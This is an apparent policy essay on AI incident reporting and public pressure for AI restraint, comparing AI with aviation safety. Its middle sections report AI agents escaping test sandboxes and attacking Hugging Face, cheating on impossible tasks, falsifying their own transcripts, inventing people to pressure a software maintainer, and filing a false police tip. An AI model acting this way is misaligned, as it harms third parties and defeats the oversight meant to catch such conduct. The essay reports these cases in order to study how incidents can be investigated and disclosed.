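A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and it lets manufacturers and airlines contribute experts but not lawyers. Federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fight over the wording of its reports. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them for every aircraft of the same design. In January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s the day after a panel blew out of one.

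Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 that airlines worldwide had one passenger death per 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, and one per 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. Nobody can say how much of this 39-fold improvement came from reporting, because airlines also got better engines, collision warnings and crew training over the same period.

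Reports also don't help unless someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near a Washington airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that the FAA already had records of 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other near that airport.

### Suleyman's 60 days

In 2023, Suleyman made a more modest proposal for AI, telling 80,000 Hours that anyone who found a weakness should disclose it to the companies in confidence "for 60 days or so" before it became public. He wanted this to be an industry habit and thought a legal requirement would be "a bit complicated."

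The idea of a disclosure deadline comes from software security, where researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A deadline suits flaws that a company can patch, but developers often can't reliably remove a bad tendency from a model within 60 days, so publication might alert attackers to the problem before anyone had a fix. The 60 days also start only when someone notices the problem, and in 2026 developers often noticed late.

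### Databases and reporting duties

The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers have run since 2020, lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor that searches the news automatically. Both rely mainly on published accounts, so they omit most near misses, which are what make the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) useful.

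AI companies share some of their failures privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that all its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement is close to what Suleyman proposed, but it sets no date for publication, and outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

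Lawmakers have added reporting duties, though with less protection for the reporter than in aviation.

| | ASRS | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Developers of frontier models | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| What they report | Unsafe events and conditions, mostly near misses | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches |
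| How fast | Within 10 days to avoid a penalty | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; the code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who learns of it | NASA, then the public without names | The state's emergency office, with anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 | The AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Protection | Confidentiality and a waiver of penalties | Safety staff may not be punished for speaking up; no waiver for the company | Whistleblower law covers staff; no waiver for the company |

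New York's law will give developers only 72 hours from 2027.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off their safety filters for the test and confined them to a closed environment. Agents running on the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days before Hugging Face stopped it, without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the following week.

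California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had died or been injured, and the law makes an exception for certain safety tests. Its clause on deception might have covered agents that tampered with their own records, but only if they had also materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Even a required report would have gone to the state's emergency office, not to the public or to other developers. KQED noted at the time that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed such escapes, though other developers may have had escapes they did not disclose.

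OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. Those agents looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another shared a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI initially said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI's software would score them. The agents believed the software would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but OpenAI had apparently never built that check. A developer that read only OpenAI's initial account might have secured its answer keys and still left agents with impossible tasks and a reason to cheat. Crash investigators provide this kind of correction in aviation.

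But the investigators had much less power than the NTSB. They spent six days on site over three visits, all at OpenAI's invitation. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, kept its own investigation and planned fixes out of scope, and could redact any non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except what the report noted.

METR also disclosed in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing. It still stood by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not face that trade-off. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted a neutral body to have "NTSB-level access," by law if necessary.

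METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review these investigations.

### A British test and Anthropic's disclosures

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,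 and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm.

AISI was unusually frank about its own mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had not reconsidered that choice quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs it had also misconfigured the task, so the agent wrongly believed it had to go beyond the permitted scope to succeed. AISI added that the misconfiguration did not fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

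Impossible or apparently impossible tasks contributed to both incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two weeks before the British test, but METR did not publish its finding about impossible tasks until August 26. A confidential alert within days of the attack might have prompted AISI to check its tasks and restrict internet access before running the test, much as a warning from United could have helped TWA's pilots in 1974. But OpenAI would have had to discover the attack and understand its cause much sooner than it did.

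AISI and Anthropic published further analyses in October. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty." AISI replayed the scenario and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This finding is useful to other evaluators because it rules out an easy fix.

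Anthropic had meanwhile found similar failures of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on July 30 that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a supposedly closed environment connected to the internet and that models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable."

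Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another change, an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI also decided to introduce monitoring that can block actions in real time. Other developers can copy these fixes, but no authority has ordered them to.

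### California's suit

Officials in several states treated the Hugging Face attack as a possible violation of the law. On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released a letter in which several states demanded explanations from OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity by its models, and Ruberry (2026) reported that the company's legal risks were growing.

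California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The suit also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards. It relies partly on OpenAI's admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

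Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how open the company has been. Bonta says it answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI invited outside investigators and published its own account, but Bonta's complaint concerns the many incidents about which the company has said much less.

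California wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, the return of improper gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the company and its foundation, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for each person a company misled. Misleading statements to a million customers could then cost each defendant $2.5 billion, so OpenAI may face far more liability for what it said about its safeguards than for the incidents themselves.

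Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the false police tip, which Anthropic had disclosed only five weeks before. The group seeks a court order rather than damages.

### Whether liability silences reporting

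These lawsuits give companies a reason to disclose less. Plaintiffs used Anthropic's disclosure against it within weeks, and Bonta quoted OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents in the state's complaint. Developers that disclosed nothing about their own escapes gave plaintiffs much less evidence.

Suppose a company would lose $10 million by reporting an incident, and outsiders would discover one in ten of the incidents it hid. If the company would also lose $10 million when a hidden incident was discovered, hiding one would cost $1 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the law would have to raise the cost of a hidden incident that is discovered above $100 million or cut the cost of a reported one below $1 million. Better detection would lower the $100 million threshold, to $20 million if outsiders discovered half of all hidden incidents.

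But a broad immunity would remove a reason to prevent incidents. OpenAI could have made its test environment more secure, checked its tasks and watched its agents more closely. All of that takes time and money. The people whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into never agreed to take part in its tests. If the company could escape all liability by filing a report, those people would bear the losses when it saved money on precautions.

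The lawsuits also don't prove that voluntary openness was working before. Hugging Face had detected the attack itself, so OpenAI might not have been able to keep it secret. According to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026), which quotes a CNBC report, OpenAI told Bonta's investigators there had been 80 incidents but didn't give them the details they had requested. Legal pressure led OpenAI to disclose the number, but fear of liability may be one reason it didn't share details that others could learn from.

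Aviation combines limited immunity with liability. ASRS protects individuals who report inadvertent errors, but not in cases of accidents, crimes or repeated violations. Crash victims' families can still sue the airline and the manufacturer. Authorities also punish deception. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about the 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people.

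By those standards, OpenAI would not deserve a waiver for the Hugging Face attack, which harmed another company and was one of many incidents, but an OpenAI engineer who promptly reported a misconfigured test would deserve one. AI companies and their staff could report near misses to a neutral body that removes their names, and a rule could bar anyone from using the report itself as evidence. Victims could still sue over the harm, and officials could still punish a company that hid an incident or lied about its safeguards.

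The rule on evidence would be harder to apply in AI than in aviation. A plane crash leaves wreckage, radar tracks and often witnesses, while most of the evidence about an AI incident is in the developer's records. If plaintiffs could not use the developer's report, they might have no other evidence. Lawmakers would therefore have to preserve plaintiffs' right to obtain the underlying records, and someone would have to make sure that the developer kept them.

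### What aviation has and AI lacks

Even a well-designed reporting system would have less to build on in AI:

- Shared designs: hundreds of airlines fly the same Boeing and Airbus models, so one fix can protect them all. Each AI developer trains its own models, and a change that corrects one may not work on another. Lessons about test environments transfer more easily, since AISI saw agents from two developers misbehave in the same test.
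- An investigator with legal powers: the NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash. METR needed OpenAI's invitation.
- Trustworthy records: pilots can't rewrite a flight recorder in midair. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.
- A common interest in trust: a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline, so competitors gain by helping one another prevent the next one. AI developers compete partly on their reputation for safety, and details of a failure can reveal how they train their models. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from its agents' reasoning for this reason.
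- Authority to order a fix: the FAA can ground every aircraft with the same defect. No American agency has a similar standing power to make all AI developers correct a faulty test environment.

Congress could create an investigator and give a regulator the power to order fixes, but both would need money and expert staff. The NTSB, which also investigates rail, road and shipping accidents, has a budget of about $140 million a year, 14 times that of the federal government's center for testing AI.

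## Public movements for restraint

The agenda's ninth step is public pressure. Suleyman and Bhaskar expect companies and governments to neglect the other steps unless citizens demand them, and they want movements to create the "we" that could make that demand. Since 2023, campaigns against dangerous AI have collected many signatures but drawn small crowds. Campaigns against data centers, mostly over electricity, water and secrecy, have helped stop projects worth tens of billions of dollars.

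### How movements change policy

Voters can remove officials, and a credible threat to do so is often enough to change how officials act. Protesters can block a project until it becomes too slow or expensive. They can also make a company so unpopular that politicians refuse its money and recruits go elsewhere. Campaigners can sue, as a group of nonprofits did in November 2026 over the conduct of AI agents. Employees can tell the public things that only insiders know.

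The book's best-known example of popular resistance, the Luddite movement, failed. From 1811 these English textile workers smashed machines that they blamed for cutting their wages. Some employers raised pay for a while, but the government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made machine breaking punishable by death. Industrial growth eventually made the Luddites' descendants much richer, but the gains came too late for the weavers themselves.

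The Luddites had almost no means of pressure besides breaking machines, since most working men could not vote and the law banned trade unions. People who oppose AI today can vote, sue and organize openly. The Luddites' defeat is therefore weak evidence that resistance to a useful technology must fail.

### Two appeals and a bestseller

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

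No frontier developer paused, and Musk registered xAI that month. But politicians did respond to the letter. In April, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act called parts of the letter alarmist but shared its central concern and asked for a world summit on AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit. He had met the same three executives two weeks before the announcement, so the letter was at most one of several causes.

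In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. They argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals that AI systems acquire in training. They conclude that a system far more capable than people would probably pursue goals incompatible with human survival and be able to achieve them.

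Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s running at 40% of full speed would need almost 1,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Many safety researchers agree that developers can't reliably choose a model's goals but doubt that disaster is nearly certain, since training might produce flawed but tolerable goals.

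In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a second appeal, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The statement set no threshold that a regulator could apply, which probably helped it attract people who agree on little else. Two weeks after the appeal, Suleyman launched Microsoft's superintelligence team.

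### Protests and hunger strikes

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 to campaign for an international treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful models. The group keeps to lawful protest and lobbying. In June 2025 about 60 of its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing its safety tests. Two months later, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter from PauseAI making the same accusation. The campaign worked as well as it did because outsiders could check whether Google had kept its promise.

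Stop AI, a smaller American group, uses civil disobedience to seek a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and police have arrested several of them. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff there to stay indoors after an apparent threat from a man who had been linked to the group. Stop AI said it remained committed to nonviolence, but even one such threat can shift public attention from the company to the protesters.

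In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went without food for 30 days outside Anthropic's headquarters. Two other men held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company changed its plans.

A march past AI companies' London offices in February 2026 drew a few hundred people. Opposition to data centers attracted far more people. One online petition against a proposed project in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures that spring, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

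### Jacob Coxon and other insiders

Insiders have occasionally won concessions that protesters could not. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and said it would not take back their shares. That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked for the right to warn the public about risks. California's Senate Bill 53 later gave some safety staff legal protection.

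Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a much larger audience. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic before announcing his resignation on X on September 8, 2026. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

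Coxon gave up money to say this, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still had OpenAI shares, which could lose value in an industry-wide slowdown. But he revealed no hidden misconduct, and his warning carried weight mainly because of where he had worked. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to do so later.

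The warning became harder to dismiss when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

Four days after the post, Dario Amodei published his plan to slow the frontier, and Sam Altman matched part of it. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei gave other reasons, and he could hardly have worked out a detailed offer to outside evaluators in four days. Coxon may have influenced the plan's timing and the attention it received more than its contents.

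### Opposition to data centers

Residents who oppose a data center have a major advantage over people who oppose an AI model, because a data center's developer usually needs local permission to build. A council can refuse to rezone the land, and a state can withhold an environmental permit.

Two organizations track the results. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* report calls that quarter the worst on record for developers. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counts only projects that opponents have stopped or stalled. It found 16 stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied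 seven of them, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's longer study, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), goes back to January 2024.

| Period | US projects affected | Announced value | What the count includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to May 2026 | 46 | $137–172 billion | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled | Gutierrez |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed | Data Center Watch |
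| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed | TechSpot |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped | McLaren |

The rows overlap and use different definitions, so they can't be added together. Announced values also include money that developers might never have spent. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) also attributes delays to limited power and shortages of grid equipment. Gutierrez left out projects that failed for those reasons, so his count is the more reliable measure of what opponents achieved.

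Only 15 of his 46 projects had a disclosed power capacity, but those 15 together would have used about 8.2 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that could run almost six million H100s, roughly 200 times as many as a developer needs to perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. No treaty or licensing requirement has blocked nearly that much computing power from being built where its owners wanted it.

Some of the blocked data centers will still be built elsewhere, because a developer refused by one county can apply to the next or go abroad. Opposition can also fail, as in Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data center began weeks after residents voted against it, according to Lichtenberg (2026). Gutierrez found that poorer communities and those with more nonwhite residents were almost absent from the successful cases, so opposition may push data centers toward people with less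 power to refuse them.

Most opponents want to protect their towns, and few need to believe that AI is dangerous. In the seven cases that Gutierrez studied closely, people complained most consistently about secrecy, such as nondisclosure agreements and developers' refusal to name the company that would use the site. Fortune (2026) describes a 250-megawatt project that a developer withdrew after zoning changes and protests over water, air quality and costs.

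These motives make the restraint fragile. A developer that names its customer, pays for new power lines and recycles its cooling water has answered the main complaints and can then train any model it likes. A Politico poll cited by the Uptime Institute (2026) found that support for a local data center would halve if the center added $10 to monthly energy bills. A company that covered that $10 might win much of the support back.

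Still, this layer is independent in a way that the rest of the agenda isn't. TechSpot reports 843 opposition groups in 49 states. A new president can revoke an executive order but can't easily change thousands of local zoning decisions unless Congress overrides them.

The largest success so far is in New York. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, for up to a year. Her office said in *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* that the state would use the time to write rules protecting electricity customers and the environment. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that the legislature had already passed its own one-year moratorium.

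### Support for rules and the priority voters give them

Americans have favored AI regulation by large margins for years. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute that year, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The Gallup result is better evidence because the institute was campaigning for a ban.

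Few voters treated AI as urgent. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, about 1% or fewer mentioned AI or technology, far behind the economy, immigration and the quality of government. Supporting a rule in a survey takes no effort, and a politician who ignores the 80% who support it loses few votes if almost all of them vote on other issues. A company that dislikes the rule, however, may spend millions to stop it.

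Data centers gave people a more immediate reason to care. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports national opposition, and a Bowling Green State University poll in October 2026 found 71% of Ohioans in favor of a temporary ban on new construction. These polls help explain why candidates began to campaign on data centers, but they don't show that voters rank AI safety any higher than before.

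### The 2026 midterms

Two networks of super PACs opposed each other on AI policy in the 2026 elections. (A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

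Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore punished a legislator who had regulated the industry, which might deter others from doing the same, but it did not get a nominee friendlier to the industry.

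After that the networks became cautious. A few days before the November vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, putting $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races also lost.

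Those defeats are weaker evidence of a revolt against AI than they seem. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans without AI money also lost. Much of the failed spending in the headlines also came from the cryptocurrency industry. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the two industries' committees had backed the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races called. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) attributes about $170 million of the industries' $250 million to crypto.

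Local ballot measures give clearer evidence because people voted directly on data centers. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 such measures and supported restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, enough for about 18,000 H100s, and five others approved outright bans. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory, and places with enough opponents to force a vote are not typical of the country.

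Data centers also featured in winning statewide campaigns. In Texas, the new Democratic senator, James Talarico, wants to end a sales tax exemption for them, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Ohio's Sherrod Brown won his Senate race after calling his opponent "the face of data centers." But an analysis by The Daily Yonder, a rural news site, found that nearby data centers had a mixed effect on the vote in rural counties.

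### Which changes the public caused

Public pressure most clearly caused the local bans and many of the canceled projects, because residents voted for the bans or officials refused permission after residents objected. Its role in New York's pause is nearly as clear, since Hochul acted after legislators had passed a moratorium and four months before her own election. OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements followed directly from Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage.

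It is harder to tell how much public movements contributed to state safety laws. Advocacy groups campaigned for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and broad public support probably made them easier to pass. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, even though most Californians favored it in polls commissioned by supporters of regulation. This suggests that companies' objections still determined how strict a law could be.

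Other measures had different origins. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the pause letter. American officials designed the chip controls to hold back China. Andy Burnham appealed for international guardrails after a warning from the AI Security Institute, and no mass protest had demanded that he do so. The companies' pauses in autumn 2026 followed incidents and rapid progress as well as Coxon's warning.

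The public clearly caused some changes, but none of them limits what a developer may train. Campaigners for AI safety could gain most by joining the data center movement, and some politicians already connect the two causes. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers in December 2025, he said it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. After the midterms, leading House Democrats, including Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, urged a national moratorium, according to the Alabama Reflector. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but to enact a moratorium they would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority to override his veto.

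## Why the momentum of 2023 reversed in 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's AI reporting rules, tried to stop states from writing their own, and warned other countries against regulating too much. Public opinion can't explain this change in national policy, because Americans favored AI regulation by large margins that year. The European Union also gave up one proposed law and moved to delay parts of another, but California and New York passed new safety laws. Some of the concern of 2023 returned in 2026, while Trump was still president, but few of the rules were restored.

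### From the inauguration to Paris

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), in which he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." He also told his advisers to look for anything officials had done under Biden's order that might obstruct the new policy, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*. The revocation immediately removed the basis for reporting large training runs, but it took longer to settle what would happen to work agencies had already finished.

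On the day of the inauguration, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, and let anyone download its weights. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. That figure left out salaries, experiments and the purchase of the chips, but it alarmed investors who had assumed that frontier AI would always require enormous spending. On January 27 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

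Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety (Nover, 2025). He said the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to Europe.

That same day the European Commission adopted a work program that included a plan to withdraw its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal and that technology companies had been pushing for simpler rules. Critics called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake," while people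 in the industry hoped it would make fragmented regulation more coherent (ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*).

Vance's speech probably did no more than help to end a proposal that was already failing. Datta and Hartmann (2025), in *EU*, linked the withdrawal to his criticism, and the timing fits. But lawmakers had made no significant progress on the proposal since 2022, according to Euronews' *EU Commission to decide whether to scrap AI liability rules by August* (2025). Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) allows that American opposition may have played a part, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit.

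### The fight over state laws

State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and companies complained that they might have to follow 50 sets of rules. Congress can prevent this through preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal law on the same subject. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with almost no federal rules to replace them. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

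Trump released his AI Action Plan on July 23. The White House's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Most of the plan's proposals were meant to speed up AI development, for instance through faster permits for data centers. Trump also wanted agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. But the administration had not abandoned safety work altogether, since the plan supported research on interpretability and control, and federal testing for national security risks.

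Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11 Trump acted without Congress, telling the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. California was the most exposed because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state (The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order*, 2025).

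Within days of Trump's order, Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, pointed out that a president can sue a state but can't repeal its laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

Federal pressure may have had more effect in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act covered automated decisions in areas like hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. Polis had expressed doubts about the original when he signed it, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change.

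The administration kept looking for a firmer legal basis for overriding state AI laws. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In June it offered to support online safety laws, including age verification, if Congress would block state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal rules already overrode conflicting state laws like Colorado's, but neither this statement nor the proposals to Congress were statutes.

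Some Democrats were willing to accept a narrower form of preemption. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described a bipartisan House proposal in June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On November 19, 2026, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan called instead for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in force.

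Europe's second retreat came in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months. In July, it had refused a similar request from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML. It now argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. EU lawmakers agreed to a delay in 2026 but left the duties of frontier developers in place.

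### The case for deregulation

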